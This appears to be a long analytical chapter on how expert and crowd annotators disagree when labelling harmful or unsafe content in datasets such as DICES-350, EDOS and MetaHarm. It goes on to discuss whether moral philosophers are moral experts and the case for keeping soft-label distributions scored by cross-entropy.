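In DICES-350, each pair consists of one crowd rater's label and the gold label for the same conversation. Researchers calculate the disagreement expected by chance by pairing every crowd label with every gold label across all conversations.

The overall xRR was 0.20. Given how often each side used each label, this means that a randomly chosen rater gave the experts' answer on about 58% of conversations, compared with 47% by chance. (The calculation counts "unsure", which made up 6% of ratings, as a separate answer.)

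A low xRR, such as 0.20, can reflect disagreement among crowd raters as well as an expert's departure from the crowd. In the first section's example, annotators split 70/30 on half the items and 30/70 on the other half. An expert who sided with the majority on every item would still disagree with a random annotator 30% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the xRR would be 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40.

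The differences between kinds of conversation are more informative than the overall score. The table shows agreement on each reason for calling a reply unsafe, and on overall safety for the most common topics.

| Reason | xRR | Topic | xRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political affiliation | 0.40 | Health | 0.28 |
| Harmful content | 0.31 | Racial | 0.18 |
| Unfair bias | 0.24 | Political | 0.18 |
| Misinformation | 0.22 | LGBTQ+ and homophobic | 0.17 |
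| Policy-specific rules | 0.13 | Misinformation | 0.15 |
| | | Bigoted | 0.15 |
| | | Gendered and sexist | 0.08 |

Policy-specific rules scored low because experts and raters cited policy about equally often but for different conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that a company's rules may rest on sensitive information or internal context that crowd workers don't have. Experts therefore have an advantage in knowing what the company has decided, but they could have that advantage without being any better at judging right and wrong.

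Ignorance of policy is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement over gendered and sexist conversations. These make up about 10% of the dataset, or roughly 35 conversations, so the 0.08 figure is imprecise. Wang and colleagues checked whether confusion could explain the disagreement and found that the share of raters choosing "unsafe" varied relatively little within this topic. They conclude that the crowd consistently saw these conversations differently from the experts.

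Experts and crowd raters also gave different reasons for their labels. Experts cited bias about gender or sexuality at a rate of 11.5%, against 2.8% for the crowd, and bias about inherited attributes at 24.6%, against 11.6%. The crowd more often objected to harmful advice and to the chatbot going along with insults aimed at itself. Where the majority label conflicted with the gold label, experts cited both kinds of bias even more often than usual and harmful advice less often. Experts therefore mostly added a concern about prejudice that crowd raters either hadn't noticed or didn't consider serious enough.

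Experts and raters agreed far more about violence than about personal insults. The correlation between the gold labels and the crowd's average ratings was about 0.96 for violent or gory conversations and 0.25 for personal insults. Some topics have very few conversations, so the exact values mean little. A correlation also doesn't show whether the crowd is consistently more lenient than the experts. If 45% of raters call the worst replies unsafe and 10% call the others unsafe, the correlation with the experts can be high even though the majority label for every reply is "safe".

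### Which raters agree with the experts

No demographic group agreed closely with the gold labels. White raters had the lowest agreement (xRR) of any ethnic group, at 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.20 to 0.22. Men scored 0.21, women 0.19, and the three age groups between 0.18 and 0.23. Wang and colleagues caution that the lower score for White raters may not be robust. It seems to arise because White raters said "safe" more often than other groups, which lowers their agreement in a sample where experts labelled half the conversations "unsafe".

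Group differences can matter much more for a single conversation. In one, the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great! I will be here when you return!" The gold label was "unsafe", which matched the judgment of 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters.

These figures imply that at least 53% of all 104 raters said "unsafe", so the gold label didn't override this crowd, though it often would have overridden a different one. If three raters came from a population that answered as the White raters did, a majority would say "unsafe" only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a population that answered as the Black raters did. Whether the same expert decision overrides or confirms the crowd can therefore depend on whom the dataset's makers recruit. Where most annotators are White, an expert's override could restore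 a judgment that is common among the people a remark threatens.

Experts can also impose a rule that has little to do with anyone's moral judgment. In another conversation, a user celebrating the Fourth of July offered to set off fireworks for the chatbot, and the chatbot said it liked the sound of a Catherine wheel. The experts labelled the conversation "unsafe" because it discussed regulated goods. Firework laws differ between American states, so a rater could reasonably have seen it as a harmless holiday chat. Wang and colleagues don't report how the crowd voted on this conversation, but they do for the remark about Asian people's bodies described in the first section, where the gold label overrode the majority.

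A company may have good reasons for a cautious rule about fireworks, such as legal liability in the strictest states. But a developer who uses the gold labels as a general safety standard would train a system to treat the fireworks chat and the lynching remark as the same kind of failure. A different specialist might also have labelled some conversations differently. Experts disagree on principle too, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found for mental-health advice.

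### New crowd labels for sexist comments

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) later collected up to 23 new labels for each of 1,200 comments from EDOS and 400 from the misogyny dataset of Guest and colleagues. Their 43 annotators were crowd workers in the United Kingdom, who received the relevant parts of the original guidelines.

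Experts settled the disputes over sexism in EDOS, and the annotators of the misogyny dataset resolved theirs in expert-led meetings, although Jiang and colleagues describe the original labels as majority votes. They are therefore comparing a crowd majority with labels that experts helped to decide.

The two matched on 70.8% of items. Together with the published totals, that figure determines how they differed:

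| | Original label: sexist or misogynistic | Original label: neither |
|---|---|---|
| New majority: sexist or misogynistic | 191 | 312 |
| New majority: neither | 155 | 942 |

The crowd was more lenient than the experts in DICES-350, but stricter here. The new crowd majority flagged 503 items, compared with 346 originally. In about two-thirds of the 467 disagreements, only the crowd considered the item sexist or misogynistic.

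These disagreements are weaker evidence of a difference in opinion than those in DICES-350. Krippendorff's alpha among the crowd workers was 0.02, so they agreed barely more often than chance. The majority label retained some information, because it flagged 55% of the items with a positive original label and 25% of the others. But answering "neither" to every item would have matched the original labels 78% of the time, more often than the crowd did. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that workers from the platform they used may provide unreliable data on sensitive topics.

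The researchers also measured three attitudes:

- Right-wing authoritarianism is a leaning towards tradition and cultural conservatism. Annotators with high scores were more likely than those with moderate scores to label a comment sexist or misogynistic.
- Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between social groups. High scorers were less likely to apply the label.
- Hostile neosexism involves rejecting women's demands and believing that feminism puts men at an unfair disadvantage. High scorers were again less likely to apply the label.

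Annotators with more authoritarian views tended to find more sexism, and Jiang and colleagues suggest a link with benevolent sexism. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, benevolent sexism also went with more "hateful" labels. So when an expert rejects a "sexist" label, the annotator may have objected to coarse language about women for traditional reasons rather than from a broader feminist view.

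The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were only 43 annotators. If the results are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no labels, high authoritarianism multiplied the odds of a positive label by about 14, with a margin of error from about 2 to 90. *Very* high scores had no clear effect, which Jiang and colleagues can't explain. An apparent difference between men and women disappeared after they corrected for testing several factors at once. The analysis predicts how often people apply the label, not how often they agree with the original one, so it doesn't show which attitudes the experts' decisions favoured.

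### YouTube videos and a broad definition of harm

For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had "domain experts", crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo classify 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The experts were ten communication and digital media students trained on the project's categories, and most videos received only one expert label. Three crowd workers and three runs of GPT-4-Turbo also labelled each video, and the crowd label and the model label were each decided by majority vote.

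The experts labeled 77.8% of the videos harmful, the crowd 65.2% and GPT-4-Turbo 54.0%. Some videos had no usable label because YouTube had removed them or no majority emerged. Excluding those videos, the shares are 82%, 74% and 57%.

The researchers found the videos with search terms such as "dead body" and "get rich quick", on channels known for harmful content, and in existing collections of conspiracy and hate videos, so these shares don't describe YouTube as a whole. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) also defines harm unusually broadly. Its six categories include online gameplay, scenes of smoking or drinking, and titles such as "You won't believe". The researchers call the same ten students "trained annotators" there, which is a better description. The students' advantage was knowing the categories well, so when they label a gameplay video harmful,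 they are applying the scheme's definition.

Jo and Wojcieszak don't publish the percentage of videos on which the crowd or the model matched the experts. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which for a yes-or-no label is the average of two rates: how often an annotator says "harmful" when the experts do, and how often it says "harmless" when they do. Guessing scores 0.50. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70 and the crowd 0.52. Combined with the overall shares, these scores imply roughly the following:

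| | Crowd | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Says "harmful" when experts do | 75% | 65% |
| Says "harmful" when experts say "harmless" | 71% | 25% |
| Matches the experts overall | 67% | 66% |
| Match expected by chance | 66% | 55% |

The raw match rates are almost the same, but the crowd's is close to what chance would produce. Workers marked videos as harmful nearly as often when the experts considered them harmless as when the experts considered them harmful. Haste probably explains much of this. The median worker finished 25 videos in about 18 minutes, or 44 seconds per video, and alpha among the workers was only 0.21. The researchers let workers skim longer videos and screened workers with five questions at the start, which nearly 94% passed.

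The model's higher score doesn't show that it judges harm better than people do. It was given a written list of the categories with its instructions, and it may simply have applied that list more consistently.

Jo and Wojcieszak offer the videos on which all three agreed as ground truth. This subset contains 5,109 harmful and 589 harmless videos, together 29% of the total. It leaves out every case where the experts and the crowd disagreed, so anyone who uses only this subset can't see what the experts changed. It also contains few clickbait videos, although clickbait was the harm the experts identified most often. Only a tenth of its videos are harmless, so a system trained on it would have few examples of acceptable content to learn from.

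Even unanimous agreement is weak evidence here. All three agreed on "harmful" for 26% of the videos, and they would have done so for about 27% if each had labelled independently at its own overall rate of "harmful". Together, the published counts imply at least 317 more videos than the dataset contains, so small differences in these shares mean little.

MetaHarm's larger ground-truth folder contains 14,019 videos that at least two of three sources (experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo) labeled harmful. The crowd and GPT-4-Turbo can outvote the experts, so the "ground truth" sometimes contradicts the expert label. The dataset also includes each source's labels separately, so users can check individual videos.

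### AI-generated images

In DICES-350, experts found bias that the crowd missed. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the opposite for images. For 25% of the images, most experts chose "safe" while a demographically diverse group of raters chose "unsafe". Disagreement was high for images that reflected social biases, which the raters flagged and the experts did not. The paper concludes that experts alone would probably miss some safety problems.

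The direction of disagreement between experts and the crowd can depend heavily on which images researchers choose, which is an important qualification to the DICES result. *Whose View of Safety?* introduced DIVE, a set of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image. Each pair already had six opinions, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from "policy raters" trained in safety guidelines. The researchers wanted divisive images, so they first chose pairs with three "unsafe" opinions out of six, then pairs with two.

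The submitter always said "unsafe", so a pair with three "unsafe" opinions had only two from the five policy raters, and a pair with two had only one. Most policy raters had therefore called all these pairs safe, and a crowd could disagree with that majority only by being stricter. A comparison based on such images could make experts look lenient even if they and the crowd were equally strict across all images.

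DIVE provides better evidence about differences within the crowd. Its 637 raters came in equal proportions from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of them judged each prompt-image pair on a five-point scale. *Whose View of Safety?* reports a 57% probability that a random Black rater gives a higher score for personal harm than a random White rater, and a 55% probability that a random woman gives a higher score than a random man. Both gaps shrink when raters estimate how harmful other people would find the image.

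Members of some groups also agreed noticeably more with each other than with other raters. This was measured by dividing the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else (xRR), so a value above 1 means that people agree more with their own group. Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored about 1.4. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern, so experts who overrule these raters may be removing a view the raters share.

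### What experts change, and in which direction

Three of the comparisons allow a direct look at how often each side flagged an item.

| Dataset | Flagged by experts | Flagged by the crowd majority | Effect of adopting the expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 50% | 24% | More items flagged |
| EDOS, relabelled items | 25% | 34% | Fewer |
| Misogyny dataset, relabelled items | 12% | 24% | Fewer |
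| MetaHarm, videos with a label | 82% | 74% | More |

Expert and crowd labels may differ because experts apply the project's definition while crowds stay closer to everyday usage. MetaHarm defines harm more broadly than most people would, so its experts flag more items than the crowd does. EDOS and the misogyny dataset use narrow definitions, so their experts flag fewer.

Careless work would produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random between two labels flags about half of all items, so if enough workers do this and each item has only a few labels, the share of items the crowd flags moves towards 50%. That puts the crowd's share above the experts' when experts flag 12% or 25% of items, and below it when they flag 82%. In all three of these datasets, the crowd's share is closer to 50% than the experts' and the workers agreed poorly with each other. The datasets therefore can't show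 how far people with different definitions would disagree if everyone paid attention.

DICES-350 is the best evidence that experts and crowd raters really judge some items differently. The experts flagged half the conversations, so random clicking could not have lowered the crowd's share to 24%, and the rule that one "yes" made a reply unsafe would have raised it.

In that dataset, the experts disagreed with the crowd most about sexism, other prejudice and company rules, nearly always by adding an "unsafe" label. They changed far fewer labels about violence. The image study also found high disagreement over prejudice, but its experts removed warnings the raters had given. Experts therefore seem to change labels most on prejudice, though whether they make labels stricter or more lenient depends on the policy they apply and on which items researchers select.

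## Who counts as an expert, and how far experts agree

In the comparisons so far, the "experts" were trust-and-safety specialists at a company, researchers applying their own definition of sexism, and students of communication and digital media. Wang and colleagues note that dataset makers use the word "expert" inconsistently and often leave it undefined. Depending on the dataset, an expert may be someone with a qualification, special training, or a social background relevant to the task. These kinds of experts know different things, so they can settle different disputes.

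### What each expert can settle

The people who write a policy can say what it covers. *BiaSWE* (Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of Swedish forum posts and defines misogyny broadly enough to include the opinion that feminism has gone too far. If annotators split over a post that expresses only this opinion, the people who wrote the definition can rule that it counts. But writing the definition doesn't make them better at judging whether the opinion is hateful, or whether the definition should include it.

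Doctors, lawyers and specialists in extremism can settle disputes that depend on facts in their field. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a sedative at once, and most annotators label the advice harmless. A doctor knows that stopping some sedatives suddenly can cause seizures, and can correct the label. An extremism specialist can point out that "88" in a username may be a neo-Nazi code. But annotators can agree on the medical facts and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help a competent adult refuse treatment. A doctor can describe what will probably happen to the patient, but that doesn't settle how much weight the patient's choice deserves.

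Moral philosophers can find inconsistencies. If annotators call it wrong to lie to get out of a friend's birthday dinner but not wrong to lie to get out of a colleague's leaving party, a philosopher can ask what difference between the cases justifies the two labels. If there is none, at least one label has to change, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Peter Singer (2015) accepts that his own arguments have this limit. Most people think it is wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn someone who fails to save a distant child at a similar cost. Singer wants them to change their view of the distant child, but they could also become consistent by deciding that it is fine to leave the child in the pond.

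People who have lived with a harm may recognise what outsiders miss. Wang and colleagues describe a study of Twitter images by Patton and colleagues, in which community members identified gang-related items that social work graduate students had overlooked, despite the students' specific training on gangs. This was a dispute about facts, about what the objects in the pictures meant, and the community members knew more. Experience can also help someone judge how threatening a remark is, as with the lynching remark in DICES-350. It helps less in deciding how a platform should weigh that threat against free speech.

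Some experts combine several of these qualifications. In a 2016 study, Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers' labels for tweets with those of feminist and anti-racist activists. The crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech, and systems trained on the activists' labels performed better. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that the choice of annotators affects what a hate speech detector learns. It can't show whether the activists' knowledge, experience or political commitments made the difference, or whether their labels were more correct, since labels may be easier for a system to learn just because they are more consistent.

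Experts on the same subject can also use different definitions. *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024), a review of research on online sexism, found no agreement across disciplines on what "sexism" and "misogyny" mean. The philosopher Kate Manne uses "sexism" for what justifies patriarchal norms, often by appeal to supposedly natural differences, and "misogyny" for what enforces them. By her definitions, a post claiming that women are naturally unsuited to running companies would be sexist but not necessarily misogynistic. Many computer scientists use the words interchangeably and would apply both to the post. An adjudicator who uses one set of definitions could therefore overrule an annotator who uses the other, even if neither misread the post.

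### Are moral philosophers moral experts?

None of this shows that anybody has expertise in right and wrong as such. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether they do.

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading moral philosophers denied that they were experts on right and wrong. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, so philosophers could analyse them but had no professional guidance to offer. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public". Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, disagreed. He argued that a good person could follow a perfect and undisputed moral code without thinking, but no society has such a code, so people have to work out some answers for themselves.

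Reaching a sound moral conclusion takes several steps. Someone deciding whether it is right to eat meat needs to know how far animals can suffer, how farmers treat them, and how a vegetarian diet would affect health and the food supply. They then have to decide which facts matter, combine them with their moral views, and watch for bias from liking meat. Singer concludes that people who know moral concepts and arguments well, and who have plenty of time, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than people who lack that knowledge and time.

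Singer also answers Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it, and that an honest man is therefore no kind of expert. Singer agrees that being honest is often simple. But honesty can conflict with something else. If a rich man overpays you and you could give the extra money to famine relief, caring about doing right doesn't tell you whether to return the money or give it away.

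The birthday-dinner item fits this picture well. It sets honesty against the wish for an evening at home, and perhaps against the friend's feelings. A philosopher might notice that some annotators are judging a lie told to spare the friend and others a lie told for convenience. But annotation removes much of the advantage Singer describes. The item is one sentence long, so nobody can find out how close the friends are or how much the dinner mattered. An adjudicator with hundreds of disputed items also has little time to think about each one. A philosopher would still have a better grasp of concepts and arguments than the crowd, but no more information.

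In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) defends a stronger version of Singer's claim. When you face a difficult moral decision, you gather facts, consider similar cases, look for biases and talk to people you respect, because you expect your later judgment to be more accurate than your first reaction. Moral philosophers do the same for moral questions in general, with more time, better training, access to the literature and critical colleagues. Lohmar argues that if your future self is more reliable than you are now, moral philosophers should be more reliable than the average person.

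This is a good argument for reflection, but it supports more than one way of settling the dinner example. Dataset makers could hire a philosopher, or give the original annotators the opposing arguments and a week to reconsider. Lohmar also leaves open whether people should defer to moral experts, but he thinks disagreeing with one should at least make us rethink the issue. An adjudicator could act on that by sending the item back to the annotators with an objection attached.

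Singer and Lohmar compare a philosopher with one ordinary person, whereas an adjudicator may be overruling several. Suppose there is a correct label for the dinner, "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally likely to be correct beforehand, each annotator is right 60% of the time, and the philosopher is right 75% of the time. All of them judge independently. If five annotators split three to two and the philosopher sides with the two, the philosopher's label is correct with probability

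3 / (3 + 1.5) ≈ 0.67

The 3 comes from the philosopher's odds of being right (0.75 / 0.25), and the 1.5 from the one extra vote on the other side (0.60 / 0.40). If the annotators split four to one, the majority has three extra votes and the 1.5 becomes 1.5³, or about 3.4. The philosopher's label is then correct with probability 0.47, so the majority label is slightly more likely to be right, even though the philosopher is more reliable than any one annotator.

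The calculation assumes that the annotators judge independently. If all four have absorbed the same prejudice, their votes together count for little more than one, and the philosopher should prevail. The calculation also assumes that the dinner has a correct label, which some people who disagree about it would deny.

### Expertise and authority

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) argues that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by, so philosophers have no separate moral knowledge on which to base a claim to expertise. He rejects several other familiar arguments against moral expertise, including that deep disagreement among philosophers rules it out and that moral experts would have to be easy to identify.

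The objection is quite strong in the dinner example. Suppose an adjudicator labels the item "wrong" because the best theory forbids all lies told for convenience. If part of the evidence for that theory is how well it fits ordinary judgments about everyday lies, the judgments of the 30% who see nothing wrong are a small piece of evidence against it, and the adjudicator can't simply use the theory to dismiss them.

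In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) replies that Archard's main argument fails. Even if one rejects Gordon's wider case, the argument has at least one obvious gap, because people can share a starting point and differ in how well they reason from it. Nearly everyone can add, but some people are much better at finding the mistake in a set of accounts. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, since only they can fully develop a set of moral judgments. In the dinner case, a philosopher might show that the annotators who excuse the lie are relying on a principle they reject elsewhere.

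Gordon goes further, saying that other people should follow philosophers' advice. But he admits that he offers no specific argument for this claim, as Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) point out in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*. Adjudication needs this claim, because a final label replaces other people's judgments. Archard argues against such deference on grounds of autonomy and democracy. He would have philosophers advise and coach others until they can see for themselves why one judgment is better. For the dinner, that would mean explaining the case for "wrong" to the annotators and letting them vote again, though they might still disagree.

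Priaulx and colleagues think both sides have confused expertise with authority. They draw on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who hold that people become experts by absorbing a group's unwritten know-how. In this sense, nearly everyone in Britain is an expert speaker of English, and nearly everyone has some expertise in moral judgment. Philosophers also specialise in argument and theory, which is useful on an ethics committee but doesn't entitle them to the last word. Collins and Evans likewise let specialists settle technical questions while policy-making institutions make the wider decision. A philosopher could tell the dataset's makers that the arguments for excusing the lie are poor, but the makers would still have to decide whether to record the best-supported judgment or the judgments people actually make.

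Most philosophers are less doubtful about moral expertise than Archard. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. Philosophers have an obvious stake in the answer, so the survey is better evidence of how they see themselves than of how well they judge.

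### Whether training steadies moral judgment

Researchers can test whether irrelevant details sway philosophers' moral judgments, but they can't easily test whether those judgments are right. Some philosophers have argued that biases found in lay people's judgments need not affect trained experts, a position that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the "expertise defense".

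The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman put this to the test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The scenarios concerned three well-known distinctions:

- whether harming someone as a side effect is better than harming them as a means (the doctrine of double effect);
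- whether causing harm is worse than allowing it;
- whether bad luck in how things turn out makes a person more blameworthy.

The order of the scenarios affected all three groups to a similar extent, although it should have affected the philosophers less if they had relied on settled principles. After the scenarios, the researchers asked about related general principles, and the philosophers' answers depended substantially on which scenario they had read first.

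Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, compared hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy with academics who had graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant judged two "trolley problems", in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In one, the person diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track where it kills someone, and in the other, they push or drop someone into its path. The researchers varied which problem came first.

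They also used a problem in which a disease threatens a group of people and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the classic version, the certain outcome is described either as 200 of 600 people being saved or as 400 dying. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the wording shouldn't affect the choice.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible to the order and wording of cases than other academics. The effects were no smaller when participants had to wait and think about other versions of the case, or when they were already familiar with the problems. They were no smaller even among participants who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand or were experts on these issues.

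These results count against one reason for appointing philosophers as adjudicators, that their judgments of cases are steadier. Adjudicators read disputed items one after another, and the birthday dinner may look worse after a harmless white lie than after a serious betrayal. If the order of the items changed an adjudicator's chance of saying "wrong" by ten percentage points, about 60 of 600 final labels would depend on the order. The order might also influence the principle the adjudicator uses to defend those labels. Dataset makers can reduce the problem by giving several adjudicators the items in different random orders and repeating some items later to see whether the labels change.

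The experiments leave much of Singer's and Lohmar's case unrefuted, because they tested only quick judgments of a few puzzles, on which philosophers did no better or worse than others. A short pause in an online experiment doesn't test the effect of a year of reading and debate, and nobody had the chance to answer a colleague's objections. Adjudicators with detailed guidelines may also be more consistent than people reporting their own moral view. But dataset makers usually have one person decide many short items, which is closer to the experiments than to a year of debate.

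### How far annotation experts agree

Experts who label harmful content often disagree even when they have a definition to work with. For BiaSWE, Kukk and colleagues worked with seven volunteers: a historian, an anthropologist, a finance scholar, and four people from an anti-discrimination agency, a women's organisation and an internet foundation. The volunteers helped write the definition of misogyny, labelled up to 50 posts each, and then met to discuss their disagreements.

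The dataset contains 450 posts from Flashback, a large Swedish forum known for its commitment to free speech. Two to four of the experts labelled each post.

| Question | All experts said yes | Experts split | All experts said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hate speech? | 172 | 116 | 162 |
| Is it misogynistic? | 139 | 104 | 207 |

Kukk and colleagues write that all the experts agreed about hate speech in almost two-thirds of cases, but their counts give 334 of 450, or 74%. Based on these counts, kappa for hate speech must have been roughly between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on how many experts read each disputed post and how they split. Agreement among the trained annotators of the English-language misogyny dataset was at the bottom of that range.

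If only one expert had labelled BiaSWE, users would not have known that another qualified person might have changed a quarter of the labels. An expert who agreed with every unanimous label could have labelled anywhere from 172 to 288 posts as hate speech, or 38% to 64% of the dataset. The disagreement is visible because BiaSWE had no adjudication step. Kukk and colleagues suggest adding one in future, with experts discussing and resolving their disagreements.

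Some of the splits probably had little to do with moral views. The experts saw the posts without the surrounding conversation and often had to guess what the writer meant. An expert who answered "no" to hate speech also skipped the question about misogyny, and the dataset counts that answer as "not misogynistic". The definition of misogyny includes the belief that women need protection, which an expert could easily consider misogynistic without calling it hate speech. Some apparent disagreement about misogyny may therefore have been disagreement about what counts as hate speech.

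The experts agreed less on the type of misogyny. At least two of them chose one of five categories for 185 posts, and they all chose the same one for 93 of those posts. They also used their own judgment to rate the severity of the misogyny from 1 to 10. They rarely gave the same score, but the highest and lowest scores were within three points for 91% of the posts. A developer could more safely rely on these experts to tell mild cases from extreme ones than to sort posts into categories.

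### Accountability, consistency and protection

Disagreement among experts is not in itself a reason to prefer the crowd, because crowd annotators disagree too. One reason to let experts decide is that somebody should be answerable for the label. An expert can give reasons and correct a mistake, whereas no individual makes the decision when a label is set by a majority of three strangers. Kukk and colleagues name all seven of their experts, but DICES-350 tells users nothing about the background of the specialists who set its gold labels. Unless people know which labels an expert changed and why, and have some way to object, the expert is accountable only to the employer.

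Experts can also apply the same standard throughout a dataset. This is a strong reason to use them when the dispute is about what a written policy covers, because users of the policy need similar cases to get the same label. This reason is weaker when the guidelines don't settle a case. The order of the items may then sway a single adjudicator, and a different adjudicator might have labeled many of the same posts differently. A panel makes the result depend less on one person, but if its members vote, the dataset's makers have replaced a large crowd with a small one and need to explain why these particular people should decide.

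The best reason to override a crowd is that its majority may be prejudiced against the people an item attacks. More votes would then only make the prejudiced label more certain, whereas an expert can reject it. But professional training doesn't guarantee that an expert is free of the same prejudice, and the social work students in the study by Patton and colleagues missed things that local people saw. Dataset makers who want this protection should therefore recruit adjudicators who know the harm. They should recruit more than one, because members of a group also disagree, as Black raters did about the lynching remark.

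They should also write down the principle that justifies the override, for example that a group's unpopularity is no reason to tolerate threats against it. People can then challenge the principle without accepting that the adjudicator knows more about right and wrong than everyone else.

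## Keeping the distribution of labels instead

Dataset makers can keep every label instead of choosing between the majority's and an expert's. The birthday-dinner item would then enter the dataset as 70% "wrong" and 30% "not wrong". Developers could use the item without anyone first settling which side is right, although a developer whose system must act on it will still have to choose at some point.

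### Three ways to keep the votes

The simplest way to keep the distribution is to publish the individual labels. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments in English. Each of the 4,554 comments has at least three labels from each of eight world regions. Participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values, such as loyalty and purity, so users of the dataset can compare people by their values as well as by where they live.

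Keeping the distribution of labels still involves some filtering. The D3CODE team removed anyone who failed one of five control questions about plainly inoffensive comments, which is a fair test of attention. Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment, and the researchers left these answers out of most of their analysis. Women gave this answer more often than men (5% against 3%), and North Americans more often than people in sub-Saharan Africa (6% against 2%), so the groups lost slightly different shares of their labels.

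Fleisig and colleagues also recommend publishing the number of items each annotator labelled and any rules for excluding annotators. If dataset makers leave out annotator IDs to protect privacy, users can't tell whether the same people dissented each time.

Soft labels change what a model learns. If the final label for the birthday-dinner item is "wrong", ordinary training uses a target of 100% "wrong", whereas a soft label makes the target 70%.

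An annotator model is also trained on who gave each label. It predicts how each annotator would judge a new item, and developers can combine the predictions afterwards. If three of ten annotators excuse every convenient lie, the model can learn that pattern, whereas a soft label records only that three in ten excused a particular lie. Some developers model groups instead, which requires less data per person but treats everyone in a group alike.

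### Scoring a prediction against opinion

Cross-entropy measures how well a predicted split fits the real one:

cross-entropy = − Σ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose label k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives that label. Each person's judgment carries a penalty, which is larger when the model gave the chosen label a lower probability. Cross-entropy is the average penalty, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

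For the birthday dinner, a model that predicts 70% "wrong" has a cost of

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats

Suppose 70% of annotators label an act "wrong" and 30% label it "not wrong". A model that predicts those proportions has an expected log loss of 0.61 nats on a randomly chosen annotator's label. No prediction can do better, because nobody can know which label that annotator will give. A model that is 99% confident in "wrong" has an expected loss of 1.39 nats. If an expert overrides the majority and the model learns to be 99% confident in "not wrong", its expected loss is 3.23 nats.

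A model that always predicts 50/50 has a log loss of 0.69 nats, so being 99% confident in the majority's answer scores worse than guessing. The same is true of any confidence in "wrong" above about 86%.

These figures measure how well a model fits people's opinions, not whether skipping the dinner was wrong. Even if the expert who chose "not wrong" had the better moral argument, the model that learned from the expert would still have a loss of 3.23 nats. Likewise, if 70% of a population saw nothing wrong with a slur, the best-scoring model would predict exactly that, which would describe the population well but make a bad moderation rule.

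Models usually learn from many similar items, so the effect of an override depends on how often experts make one. The previous sections used a dataset of 1,000 items that each divide people 70/30 and have three annotators. Suppose a model can't tell these items apart and learns only how often the label is "wrong".

| Training labels | Share labelled "wrong" | Cost against the population's judgments |
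|---|---|---|
| All individual labels, or soft labels | 70% | 0.61 |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.63 |
| Expert decides split items, always "wrong" | 97% | 1.10 |
| Expert decides split items, always "not wrong" | 34% | 0.88 |

Majority voting does little damage here because each item has only three annotators. By chance, the minority view wins the vote on 216 of the items, and the model learns from these that opinion is divided. With a hundred annotators per item, the majority would choose the label "wrong" for nearly every item, and the model would become far too confident. Dataset makers who pay for more labels but publish only the majority label can end up with worse training data for predicting opinion.

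The expert who always sides with the majority produces a worse fit than the one who never does, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes near-certainty and only 27 of the first expert's 1,000 final labels show any disagreement.

### How good a prediction can get

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) tried to predict how judgments divide within a real community. They collected 32,766 personal stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, together with 626,714 judgments from readers. A reader could blame the story's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Half the stories had eight judgments or fewer.

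A perfect score is impossible on such data, so the researchers needed to know the best possible score. They imagined a predictor with access to the share of the community that would give each verdict, but not to any particular reader's verdict. For the birthday dinner, this predictor would score 0.61 nats.

Eight judgments are too few to determine the true shares of verdicts for a story, so Lourie and colleagues estimated them. They first worked out how verdicts typically divide across the whole collection, then used that pattern to adjust each story's counts. For example, a story with seven identical verdicts is treated as probably a little less than unanimous. They then averaged the imaginary predictor's score over all the splits that remained plausible. In tests on simulated data with known answers, the method's estimates of cross-entropy were off by about 1% or less, even with three annotators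 per item.

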